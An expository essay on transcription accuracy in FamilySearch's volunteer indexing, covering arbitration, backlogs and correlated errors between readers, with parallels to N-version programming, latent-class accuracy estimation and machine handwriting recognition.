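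The design of the screen can also influence the ruling. *Arbitration Documentation (checking the data entered in indexing)*, from UK Indexer, a separate transcription site, describes a final line that starts as the longest of the indexers' entries, which the arbitrator can edit or replace with another entry. Starting with the longest entry makes sense when one indexer has left something out, and it would favour "Broyle" over "Boyle". But it would also favour "Daniel" over "David", and an arbitrator in a hurry might leave it unchanged.

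### What practice teaches

Before their experiment with reviewers, Hansen and colleagues analysed FamilySearch's past projects to see how often two keyers agreed. More experienced volunteers generally agreed more often, and the most experienced worked up to four times faster. The language and the type of field also made a large difference, as the 1871 Canadian census shows.

| Field | Agreement in English | Agreement in French | Disputes per 1,000 entries, English | Disputes per 1,000 entries, French |
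|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given name | 79.8% | 62.7% | 202 | 373 |
| Surname | 66.4% | 48.8% | 336 | 512 |

An arbitrator would have had to rule on more than half of the French surnames. The simple model used for Missouri's certificates implies that each keyer read about 81% of the English surnames correctly and 70% of the French ones. The volunteers' command of French may not explain the whole gap, because the French records may have been harder to read and the two keyers may sometimes have differed only over an accent. Still, FamilySearch concluded from its own work that accuracy was highest when people kept to their native language, unless they had extensive training in another, and it told arbitrators so in the press release that NGS published.

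Experience hardly helped with Canadian place names. Someone who keys thousands of pages learns the shapes of old letters, the layout of the forms and the rules of the project, but not the names of villages in Quebec. If a word could be read in three ways, a person who knows the area can often rule out two because no such places exist. A newcomer from the area may therefore do better on place names than an experienced indexer from another country.

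Arbitrators in the 1940 census had the same problem. Crow typed "Uhrichsville", a town in Ohio, and an arbitrator changed it to "Yrichsville". Crow was comfortable with German surnames in the Midwest but refused to index or arbitrate Louisiana records because the French surnames were unfamiliar. According to *Indexers & Arbitrators*, from Not Your Mother's Genealogy, Thomas McGill of FamilySearch also chose batches from places he knew.

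Reference works can partly make up for a lack of local knowledge. A census taker had written one person's 1935 residence as "Alamonte, Los Angeles". Seaver found no Alamonte in that county and entered El Monte, which does exist there, but the arbitrator changed it back. Seaver also looked up "Caddeu" in Oklahoma and entered Caddo, the only county beginning with the same four letters, but the arbitrator marked it unreadable. Whether these rulings were mistakes depends on whether the project wanted the census taker's spelling or the real place, but a searcher who types "El Monte" would probably prefer Seaver's version.

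### Rulings that make the index worse

Arbitrators often went wrong because they had not read the instructions, or because the instructions conflicted. In *Accuracy in FamilySearch Indexing*, Seaver (2012) describes a page of the 1940 census with seven blank lines that the census taker had crossed out. Seaver typed the line numbers, and an arbitrator removed all seven, which made up more than half of the 13 entries marked as errors on that page. Seaver left such numbers out of the next batch as a result, but another arbitrator added two.

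Readers of the post traced the conflict to FamilySearch's instructions. The general rule was to type the line number, but a 29-page manual for the 1940 census said to leave it out. One reader's batch fell to 82% entirely because of line numbers, which nobody would use to search for an ancestor.

Rules also changed during a project. Volunteers indexed only the passengers in the early batches of one set of passenger lists, but nearly every name on the image in later batches (North Ogden East Stake, 2013). In a later batch, an arbitrator who remembered only the first rule would have wrongly deleted crew members whom both indexers had included, or sided with an indexer who had left them out.

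More practice does not fix this. In debbiesmith1's forum thread *Reviewer contacting indexer* (2021), a former arbitrator recalled that many arbitrators had not read the instructions, even when they were expected to have experience with 30,000 records. The Family History Gathering's *The Spiritual Aspects of Indexing and Abitrating* (2016) advised arbitrators to stick to a few projects and to index several batches of each before judging anyone else's. In its example of a woman named Nancy, whose father's surname was Fisher, the arbitrator had to know that maiden names came before married names in the surname field and notice from the father's entry that Fisher was a maiden name.

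These stories show how arbitration fails but not how often. As Crow points out, indexers saw only the rulings against them, not the many disputes the arbitrator had decided in their favor. Indexers could also be wrong about the rulings they disputed. Seaver read a Japanese given name as "Teruishi" and disputed the arbitrator's "Teruichi". A reader searched for both and found that Teruichi was a common man's name, while Teruishi did not seem to be. In April 2012, McGill acknowledged to a meeting of genealogists that some rulings were wrong, but Not Your Mother's Genealogy reports no error rate from him.

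### Why the queue kept growing

The backlog grew for at least three years. *Report on the FamilySearch 1940 U.S. Census Indexing Program* (Genealogy's Star, 2012) put it at over three million images in April 2012, when 83,795 indexers and arbitrators were working on the census. It was nearly four million images in September 2013. In April 2015 it was more than six million, with about 19.5 million names.

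The arbitration workload was probably not the main obstacle. Tarr got through six batches in about half an hour on the first day, typing a new reading only about twice. If a batch takes 30 to 60 minutes to key and two people key it, one arbitrator working at that speed could keep up with 12 to 24 indexers. At that ratio, between 3,400 and 6,400 arbitrators could have served everyone working on the 1940 census, if they all put in the same hours. Tarr's batches needed no record matching, though, so the true number would have been higher.

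A new indexer could add to the queue on the first day but could not help clear it until much later, so a successful recruiting campaign made the queue longer. According to McGill's figures, the number of arbitrators rose in 2012 but did not keep pace with the number of indexers.

Many disputes were also unnecessary. An arbitrator writing in the Indiana Genealogical Society's *Marriage Indexing* (2007) complained of volunteers who typed "Ft. Wayne, Ind." when the instructions called for "Fort Wayne Indiana". If one indexer follows that rule and the other does not, every Fort Wayne marriage they index needs an arbitrator. Software can settle some such differences instead. FamilySearch later told reviewers in its help text to ignore punctuation and capital letters because an automated process would correct them before publication.

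The six million images in the queue held 19.5 million names, roughly a week's output for FamilySearch, which was publishing about three million names a day in 2015. But some records must have waited much longer. In 2012, one of Tarr's readers complained that whole states were fully indexed and still could not go online.

### Remedies and their costs

FamilySearch's first remedy was to ask for more arbitrators. It held a worldwide arbitration event in the first week of May 2015, hoping to clear at least two million images. In its press release, FamilySearch asked volunteers to index one batch for every ten they arbitrated, which would keep them familiar with the project but would also add to the queue.

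FamilySearch's longer-term plan was to send less work to arbitrators. Indexing OKC Stake relayed an August 2014 proposal to have one person key printed or typed records, with FamilySearch auditing the results instead of checking every entry. Easy fields such as age would skip arbitration even in harder projects. The best indexers' work would go directly to publication, because review or arbitration "may actually increase errors" in it. The same problem arises in the example of the skilled volunteer, where an arbitrator has to be right more than 83% of the time to do any good.

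An archive that routes work by skill has to know who is skilled, and scores from unreliable arbitrators are a poor guide. It also needs regular audits, because nobody else will notice if a trusted indexer becomes careless. Routing by language can leave disputes over French surnames waiting for a few French readers while other arbitrators have nothing to do. FamilySearch may never have put much of its plan into general use. As late as December 2018, *FamilySearch Indexing*, an article in the Church magazine *Ensign*, told volunteers that an experienced indexer checked every name.

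Feedback can reduce disputes by making indexers better. Crow learned from an arbitrator's changes that she or he had used the wrong column in a first batch, and never repeated the mistake. But a wrong ruling misleads indexers, or at least confuses them, as Seaver found with the line numbers. FamilySearch (2016) left the scores out of its new web program, explaining that they would be much less useful once it had several methods of quality control. By 2021 indexers received no accuracy figures, according to volunteers in O'Brien's forum thread *Indexing accuracy* (2021).

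Feedback can also drive arbitrators away. Not Your Mother's Genealogy quotes one who quit because Facebook friends were insulting arbitrators in general. One volunteer in Olachea-Segura's thread proposed a trial in which indexers and reviewers could both opt in to anonymous feedback. That might avoid some of the bitterness, but careless indexers and reviewers would be the least likely to join.

Appeals did little for individual records. In 2012, indexers could click "Please Review" beside a ruling they disputed. One of Seaver's readers said that a special team used these complaints to update the instructions, but did not return them to the arbitrator or redo the batch unless the whole project had too many errors. Another had understood from FamilySearch staff that nothing would happen. By 2016, The Honey Bee Buzz was encouraging indexers to appeal because arbitrators would receive the feedback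 and learn from it, so the procedure may have changed. A real appeal would need someone better qualified than the arbitrator, and FamilySearch already had too few arbitrators.

A further tier of specialists faces the same shortage, so a project has to decide which cases they see. Under FamilySearch's sequential review, a batch goes to a second reviewer if the first changes 20% or more of it. According to O'Brien's thread, this can happen three times before FamilySearch's own staff take over. The second reviewer does not know that anyone has already reviewed the batch, as a volunteer explained in genthusiast's forum thread *Sporadic Indexer* (2021), so they have no special reason to trust or suspect it.

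The 20% rule is good for finding careless indexers but not for finding individual names that are hard to read. A page of the 1940 census had 560 fields, so if the rule counts fields, a reviewer would have to change 112 of them to trigger another review. A single illegible surname would never reach a specialist this way. Missouri's system sends such names to its staff, because one disputed field is enough to hold up a certificate. When a staff member types a new version, the program fills in every field on which all three volunteers agreed, according to Brumfield and Dougan. This saves the staff time but makes them less likely to notice a mistake that all three volunteers made.

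Sometimes an archive can avoid choosing between two readings. Under FamilySearch's 2014 plan, some projects would keep the original entries in the searchable index and add the reviewer's corrections. A search for either Boyle or Broyle would then find David, even if the reviewer had picked the wrong name. Keeping both would also produce more false matches, and a historian counting the Boyles in Ohio would still need someone to decide whether David was one of them.

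## When does agreement between two readers mean that both are right?

The number of shared errors that get past an arbitrator depends on how often each reader makes mistakes and on whether they tend to make them in the same fields.

### The chance that both are wrong

Suppose reader 1 gets a share p₁ of fields wrong and reader 2 gets a share p₂ wrong. Their errors are independent if one reader's mistake on a field does not change the odds that the other made a mistake there too. In that case both are wrong on p₁ × p₂ of the fields. Error correlation, written r, measures how far the readers depart from independence. It is zero for independent errors and positive for readers who err on the same fields more often than chance would produce. The general formula is:

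chance that both err = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from scoring each reader 1 on a field they get wrong and 0 on a field they get right. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average over all fields is the chance that both err. That average equals the product of the two average scores, p₁p₂, plus their covariance. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

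Two readers can never both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of readers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of items. If the better reader errs only where the other does too, both are wrong on 5% of items, ten times as many, even though their individual error rates are the same.

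Correlation between readers' errors matters most when the readers are accurate. If two readers each get 5% of fields wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of fields. A correlation of 0.1 nearly triples that, to about 0.73%. For readers who are wrong 30% of the time, the same correlation raises the figure only from 9% to 11.1%. Gorbett and colleagues remark that the correlation term is often small next to the first term. This is true of readers who are often wrong, as many of the language models in their tests were, but not of careful volunteers.

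Garza and colleagues pooled clinical error rates of 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry, which give a rough idea of how large r might be. If all the errors that double entry missed were shared errors, r would be about 0.48. The real figure is probably lower, since some of those errors had other causes.

### Only matching mistakes stay hidden

When both readers are wrong, comparing their entries still catches the error if the entries differ. On a yes/no field, two wrong entries always match because there is only one wrong answer. On a surname, one reader may type "Boyle" for "Broyle" while the other types "Bayle", and the arbitrator can then correct the error.

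Two readers are least likely to make the same mistake on a surname when the possible misreadings are numerous and about equally likely. With ten equally likely misreadings, two wrong readers will match one time in ten. But if 80% of the people who misread "Broyle" type "Boyle", and the other 20% scatter over ten other names, two wrong readers will match about 64% of the time, so the surname is not much safer than a yes/no field. An illegible name may be worse still if both readers leave it blank.

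*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) uses this argument to accept fields from old French medical directories when two AI models agree. The models have error rates of about 8.7% and 4.4%, from which Yi calculates that both would be wrong on at most 0.4% of fields, and that even fewer errors would go undetected because the wrong answers would often differ. The point about differing answers is sound, but the 0.4% limit holds only if the models' errors are independent. Without that assumption, both could be wrong on up to about 4.4% of fields, the better model's error rate.

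### Ten thousand fields

Suppose two volunteers key the same 10,000 fields without conferring, and each gets 5% wrong. Assume for simplicity that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. If every field is equally hard, their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 25 fields (0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000) and exactly one is wrong on 950.

Now suppose 9,000 of the fields are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 1,000 are hard, with an error rate of 41%. Each volunteer makes 90 errors on the easy fields and 410 on the hard ones, so the average is still 5%. Both volunteers are wrong on about one easy field (0.01 × 0.01 × 9,000 = 0.9) and 168 hard ones (0.41 × 0.41 × 1,000), for a total of 169.

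An arbitrator then rules on every disagreement and gets 10% of the rulings wrong.

| | All fields equally hard | 9,000 easy and 1,000 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Each reader's error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Fields on which they agree | 9,050 | 9,338 |
| Fields wrong in both, never referred | 25 | 169 |
| Disagreements | 950 | 662 |
| Wrong rulings by the arbitrator | 95 | 66 |
| Errors in the final index | 120 | 235 |

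The second project's index has almost twice as many errors as the first's. Anyone managing the second project would still think it was going better, because its volunteers agree more often and its arbitrator has 30% less to do.

The volunteers in the second project never saw each other's work, and their errors were independent within each group of fields. But across the whole batch, their errors had a correlation of about 0.3, entirely because some fields were harder than others. Keeping readers apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but a blot on the page can still lead both of them to make errors.

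Agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness on hard fields than on easy ones. The volunteers agree on about 8,822 easy fields and are wrong on roughly one of them. They agree on 516 hard fields and are wrong on 168, or about a third. An archive that looked only at the overall figures would see that 1.8% of agreed fields were wrong, but could not tell from agreement alone which fields were most likely to be wrong.

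Fewer disagreements can mean that the readers have improved. If all fields were equally hard and two volunteers each got 3.4% of them wrong, they would also disagree on about 662 fields, but both would be wrong on only 12. The archive therefore cannot tell from the number of disagreements alone whether it has 12 hidden errors or 169.

A better arbitrator would not help much either. Halving the arbitrator's mistakes in the second project would remove 33 errors, and even a perfect arbitrator would leave 169. A real arbitrator might well get more than 10% of disputes wrong, because 484 of the 662 disputes concern hard fields. If the arbitrator found those fields as hard as the volunteers did, the index would have 369 errors. Single keying would have left 500, so adding a second volunteer and an arbitrator would have removed only about a quarter of the errors.

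But if the two readers' wrong answers always differ, as they might for very unusual surnames, the 169 fields that both get wrong also go to the arbitrator, who then rules on 831 fields in total and leaves 83 errors. In the project with equally hard fields, the arbitrator would see 975 disputes and leave about 98 errors. The extra errors from uneven difficulty therefore come from matching mistakes.

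### How programmers fail together

The theory behind this example comes from software engineering. Some safety-critical systems run several programs that different people wrote from the same specification. The system either takes the majority answer or shuts down if the programs disagree. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps. This method, called N-version programming, closely resembles double keying, and engineers often assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

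Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that assumption holds. They imagined a whole population of programmers who might write the program. Some share of them would get any given input wrong, and that share is in effect the input's difficulty. If a project picks two of the programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on the same input is:

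p² + variance of the difficulty

Here p is the average failure rate. In the example of the 10,000 fields, p is 0.05, so p² is 0.0025. The variance is 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.05)² + 0.1 × (0.41 − 0.05)², or 0.0144. The sum is 0.0169, or 169 of the 10,000 fields.

A variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrated the point with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

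That small difference can have a large effect when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000. If the failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate would take seventeen programs. The unevenness looks mild, since about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest cause only a tenth of programs to fail. Eckhardt and Lee chose these figures for illustration because nobody had yet measured the real ones.

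Adding readers can make errors more likely. If 60% of volunteers would misread a faded "Broyle" as "Boyle", the majority would be wrong 65% of the time with three readers and 73% of the time with nine.

The formula assumes that both readers come from the same population and so find the same fields hard. Suppose instead that one volunteer has the same 41% error rate on 1,000 French names, the other has it on 1,000 German names, and both find everything else easy. Each is still wrong on 5% of the fields, but they are both wrong on the same field only about 9 times in 10,000, less often than if their errors were independent. An archive could try to pair volunteers this way, although a volunteer who struggles with French will still add to the arbitrator's queue.

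In a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities wrote the same program, part of a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss it with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

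Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed in about 126 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed on 323 of a million cases and the one from California failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case. Instead, the California program failed on every case that the Virginia program did.

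Comparing the programs' results would still have exposed some of those failures. Each case produced 241 results, most of them intermediate steps, and Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any result was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same case but give different results. But the final output was a yes or no on whether to launch, so two programs that both got it wrong would have agreed.

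About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers off. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. In a questionnaire, the programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all those found in the preliminary analysis appeared at both.

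Knight and Leveson suggested another possible reason for so many shared faults. Compilers and tests may catch one-off slips but leave subtle misunderstandings that several people share. Something similar could happen in an archive. FamilySearch underlined unfamiliar names, which gave a volunteer a good chance of noticing "Nekvub", but not "Boyle". *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper that builds on Eckhardt and Lee's model, examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. A project that removes its volunteers' careless errors should expect fewer errors in total, but a larger share of those that remain to match.

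The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. More experience might not have helped, though, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misstating what the experiment had done. They themselves concluded only that several programs may still be more reliable than one, but less so than if they failed independently, and that a project should not rely on chance to make them different. Interest in the method has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Those models may not be very independent of each other either. In one test of numerical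 estimates, reported in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.827.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreements

An archive without a truth set cannot calculate p₁, p₂ or r directly, but with enough readers it can estimate who is usually right from its record of who disagreed with whom. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the best-known method for doing this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their data came from five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery, and the correct ratings were unknown.

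The calculation can start by treating the majority answer to each item as provisionally true and counting how often each reader departs from it. It then recalculates the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to readers with fewer apparent errors. It uses the new probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". It produces a probable answer for every item, an estimate of how common each answer is, and a profile of each reader's mistakes, which can show, for example, that someone misses many true cases but raises few false alarms.

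Weighting each reader's answer by that reader's error rate can improve on a simple vote. Suppose one reader is wrong 1% of the time and says yes, while two readers who are each wrong 20% of the time say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the odds are about six to one that the answer is yes.

Ordinary double keying does not provide enough data to estimate how often the readers are wrong. For a yes/no field with two readers, Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, count five unknowns: the share of true yeses, and two error rates for each reader, one on the yeses and one on the noes. The readers' answers supply only three independent numbers. With a third reader, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which is just enough. Missouri's third volunteer would not fully supply the missing numbers, because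 that person keys only the certificates on which the first two differed.

The method assumes that, for a given true answer, each reader's mistakes are independent of the others'. The formula in Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models* therefore multiplies the individual readers' probabilities to get the probability of a set of answers. The method also treats all items with the same true answer as equally hard, an assumption that Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) call "typically erroneous" in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*.

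These assumptions fail for the 10,000 fields. Suppose the fields are yes/no, half of them truly yes, and three volunteers read them all with the same error rates as before, 1% on the easy fields and 41% on the hard ones. The method would estimate each volunteer's error rate at 3.4%, when the true rate is 5%. It would predict less than one field on which all three volunteers are wrong, but there would be 69. Its chosen answers would be wrong on 369 fields, about ten times as many as it would predict. These estimates are too low because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, and much of the agreement here comes from shared errors.

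Walter and Irwig describe the same problem in medicine. Some patients are easy to diagnose and others are borderline, and clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same ones. The method will then underestimate everyone's error rates. If two readers make the same mistake and a third gets the item right, it may also count the third reader as wrong.

In one of Walter and Irwig's examples, two readers may have made the same errors. Three readers looked for thickening of the lung's lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked with asbestos. The method estimated that reader 2 missed 36% of the true cases, while the other two missed about 24% and 25%. Walter and Irwig point out that reader 2 may have been less accurate or may have used a different standard, but that the results would also fit if readers 1 and 3 shared errors. Three readers don't provide enough data to test this. Four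 or more do, although the test may miss the problem.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, collected two cases in which researchers could check how far the estimates were from the truth. In one, 666 people took three tests for hearing loss and a more definitive assessment. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, and researchers could check their answers against the registrar's records.

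| | False positives, estimated | False positives, actual | Missed cases, estimated | Missed cases, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Hearing test 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Hearing test 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| Grade question 1 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Grade question 2 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| Grade question 3 | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 25.0% |

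For the graduates, the method's estimate of false positives was about right, since few people invent a bad grade. But a quarter of those with a bad grade on record did not admit to it when first asked, and the method estimated that only about 2% had failed to. Presumably many of them gave the same false answer each time, and the method counted their consistent answers as correct. Spencer shows that we should expect this bias under fairly general conditions, because the method in effect selects the hidden "truth" that makes the readers look most accurate.

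Better models can allow for some of this. Han and colleagues give each item its own difficulty in their model, which they tested on dental X-rays read by five dentists who agreed surprisingly little. When human and AI judges agree, *JABER* (2026) allows for two explanations: the label is correct, or the judges share a bias. But readers' answers reveal difficulty mainly through disagreement, so an X-ray that all five dentists misread in the same way looks easy.

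Contradictions can expose some shared errors without a set of known correct answers. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two readers judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Both accept the false claim in ten of the pairs. In six of those they also accept the true one, and the contradiction reveals their mistake. In the other four they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and this check misses the error. An archive can likewise catch two volunteers who agree that a man died before he was born, but not two who agree on a plausible wrong year.

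Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if readers' errors may depend on each other in any way, no statistical method can use their answers alone to narrow down the share of items whose true answer is yes. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because readers whose answers had no connection with the truth could have produced the same pattern of agreement. Adding more readers does not help. To narrow the range, a project needs outside evidence of the readers' accuracy, such as a sample that someone has checked against the documents.

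## What changed when machines took over the first transcription?

FamilySearch stopped double keying several years before it stopped having people key records. An April 2016 FamilySearch guide described a web program in which one volunteer indexed a batch and another reviewed it. The first release had no arbitration, although FamilySearch promised to add it later. FamilySearch formally launched the program on 25 September 2017, saying it would speed up publication (FamilySearch, 2017). By September 2021, most batches went through one indexer and one reviewer, according to volunteers in genthusiast's thread.

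By then FamilySearch was preparing to replace the indexer too. A moderator in TannerJeannetteRae1's forum thread *Why the change* (2025) recalled that it began talking about AI indexing in April 2021. Later that year, Church News' *A look at how computer-assisted indexing is unlocking records on FamilySearch* explained that the software first identifies the kind of document, then reads the words, then tries to interpret them, which would include deciding which name belongs to a child and which to the father. FamilySearch labelled the records as computer-indexed and asked users to report mistakes. Its staff said the best way to help was to research one's own family, because users would run into imperfect records. So at least some of these records must have gone online before any volunteer had checked them.

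The old tool closed in April 2025. On 8 April, FamilySearch announced that its volunteers had nearly finished every current project and that it would stop supporting the platform in May (Stephanie V., 2025, *Exciting Changes Coming to FamilySearch Indexing*). Hill (2025), in *What Happened to FamilySearch Indexing?*, dates the end of traditional indexing to 21 April. Bill (2025), a volunteer who started when records were copied from stacks of paper onto floppy disks, welcomed the change in *The End of the FamilySearch Indexing Program*.

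### The 1950 census

The 1950 US census was an early national-scale trial of having volunteers check a machine-made index. The National Archives planned to release the images on 1 April 2022 with its own automated name index. Ancestry would then make a better index with its handwriting-recognition software, and FamilySearch's volunteers would check it, according to Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *FamilySearch seeks volunteers to help transcribe 1950 US census*.

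The first transcription became much faster. *Handwriting Recognition Technology* (Akenhead, 2023), a presentation on Ancestry's system, reports that the 151 million names in the 1950 census took nine days, while the 132 million in the 1940 census took six months. That is about 17 million names a day, up from 0.7 million. The nine days cover only the machine's reading, though, and more than 130,000 volunteers worked on the project, according to Deseret News.

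Volunteers first checked names. They then checked families by grouping people into households, matching each household to its address and reviewing other details. Partway through, FamilySearch cut the number of fields volunteers reviewed from 70 to 12. According to an announcement reproduced by The Family History Guide, Ancestry's software was accurate enough that an "alternative method" would deal with the other 58.

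The software's accuracy is hard to establish because neither Ancestry nor FamilySearch seems to have published an error rate. The progress reports are also hard to interpret. Deseret News quoted FamilySearch as saying that volunteers had reviewed 75 million names and were 60% done, which implies a total of 125 million names, not 151 million. Perhaps the project never intended volunteers to review every name. The 1950 census shows that software can produce a national index in days, but not how many errors it leaves.

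### What a volunteer does now

Volunteers now work through a website and phone app called Get Involved. FamilySearch's *Introducing Get Involved* describes its main tasks. In Quick Name Review, a volunteer checks a single given name or surname against the image and approves or corrects it. Full Name Review covers a person's whole name, while Family Review also covers places, events and relationships.

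| | Double keying | Indexer and reviewer | AI and Get Involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | A volunteer | A volunteer | Software |
| Second reading | Another volunteer, who sees only the image | A reviewer, who sees the first volunteer's entries | A reviewer, who sees the software's entries, for some of the names |
| What brings in a further person | Any difference between the two readings | Changes to more than 20% of the batch | Users' corrections and error reports |
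| Usual unit of work | A batch of whole records | A batch of whole records | Often one given name or surname |
| Experience needed to overrule a reading | 4,000 records indexed (in 2015) | 1,000 records indexed | None |

FamilySearch lost its second independent reading in 2016, when the reviewer began to see the first volunteer's entries. With AI indexing, FamilySearch says a volunteer may now check every name or "just the ones the computer flags as needing review". Flags are useful if the software's confidence is a good guide to its errors. But if the software reads "Broyle" as "Boyle" with high confidence, it raises no flag, and a project that reviews only flagged names will publish the wrong name.

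Most names probably get no human check. Volunteers completed about 592 million quick name reviews between September 2023 and January 2025, and 30 million full name reviews between November 2023 and January 2025, according to FamilySearch's *Get Involved*. Even if each review had covered a different one of the nearly 10 billion names that the software indexed in 2024, volunteers would have checked only about 6% of them. The true share is probably lower, since David Broyle, for example, needs two quick reviews, one for each name. However, the figures leave out Family Review.

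The gap is smaller for the records FamilySearch published in 2025. It added more than 2.2 billion searchable names and images that year, according to LDS365. That is still about five times the number of names volunteers had been reviewing each year.

FamilySearch says each review takes only a few seconds. At five seconds a name, checking 10 billion names once would take about 14 million hours, two and a half times as many as the whole Ellis Island project took. A second check of every name would double that.

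Volunteers can also ask for a particular surname or place. Someone with Colombian ancestors called Briceño can review Briceños from Colombia, and may recognise local names that FamilySearch's arbitrators couldn't work out. But people will tend to check the names that interest them, so a family with many living descendants who use the app may get far more attention than one with none, even if the software made more mistakes with the second family.

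### Why FamilySearch changed, and why volunteers objected

FamilySearch turned to machine transcription mainly because of its backlog. Church News reported that when FamilySearch finished digitizing its microfilm in 2021, the archive held information on more than 11.5 billion people in over 100 languages, and only 20% of FamilySearch's online historical records had an index. Many of the languages were difficult for people to index, and recruiting more English-speaking volunteers doesn't guarantee that a project will have anyone who can read a register in Khmer.

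FamilySearch also had a religious reason to care about those languages. Latter-day Saints perform temple ceremonies on behalf of dead ancestors, and need the ancestors' names for them. Of the 83 temples that the Church's president had announced since 2018, 55 were outside the United States, in places such as India, Cambodia and Kiribati. Ty Davies of FamilySearch told Church News that computer-assisted indexing would, for the first time, let people everywhere bring names from their own families.

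The new tasks are also much easier to take up. A volunteer can review one name while queuing at the shops, while an old indexing batch took 30 to 60 minutes. FamilySearch recommends the work to anyone who has felt overwhelmed by old handwriting. That should bring in more people, but the newcomers may be the least able to tell whether the software has misread difficult handwriting.

Volunteers noticed this problem as soon as FamilySearch announced the change. When Howell (2025), in *Indexing Reviewers Training/Experience*, asked whether newcomers would start as reviewers, another volunteer replied that everyone would be able to review, "even newbies". Others asked how people could learn to review without having indexed, and who would correct them. They pointed out that even experienced indexers ignored the instructions. Approving one surname requires less training than indexing a whole passenger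 list, but a faded surname is just as hard to read. In TannerJeannetteRae1's thread, a moderator defended the change by citing the billions of names that AI had indexed. A volunteer answered that people were mostly concerned about communication and quality, "not quantity".

The complaint about communication persisted in June 2026. By then, a volunteer had written an unofficial guide to the new process because explanations were so hard to find, as MandyShaw1 describes in *Thoughts on FamilySearch indexing and Get Involved*. FamilySearch staff replied that they neither reviewed nor supported the guide.

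The same thread shows a kind of error that barely existed when people keyed whole pages. Before a volunteer sees a page, software divides it into records, each with one main person. Volunteers reviewing Puerto Rican baptisms began receiving pages from a register's alphabetical index, which listed names and page numbers but no families. The software had treated one such page as a single record, with the first person listed as the main person and everyone else as "others". The volunteers concluded that their review tools could correct the details of a record but could not change where it began or ended.

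One volunteer thought that FamilySearch didn't need to index the page if it pointed only to baptisms elsewhere in the same book. But some such indexes point to volumes that nobody has yet photographed, and may be the only searchable evidence of those events. FamilySearch's engineers were looking into the issue.

### How accurate is machine transcription?

FamilySearch says only that its computer does "a decent job", but more precise figures are available for general-purpose AI models. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (Humphries, 2025) reports a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 50 English-language documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Humphries and Lianne Leddy chose letters, legal papers, minutes and journals from North America and Britain, about 10,000 words in total, and ran the set through the model ten times.

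They scored the results in two ways. The strict score counts any difference from the correct text, even a comma in place of a full stop. The modified score leaves out differences in punctuation, capitalization and formatting, as well as words that were ambiguous or illegible.

| Model | Strict CER | Strict WER | Modified CER | Modified WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |
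| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 10.45% | 15.65% | 7.47% | 9.88% |
| OpenAI's model | 16.81% | 23.51% | 11.9% | 16.09% |

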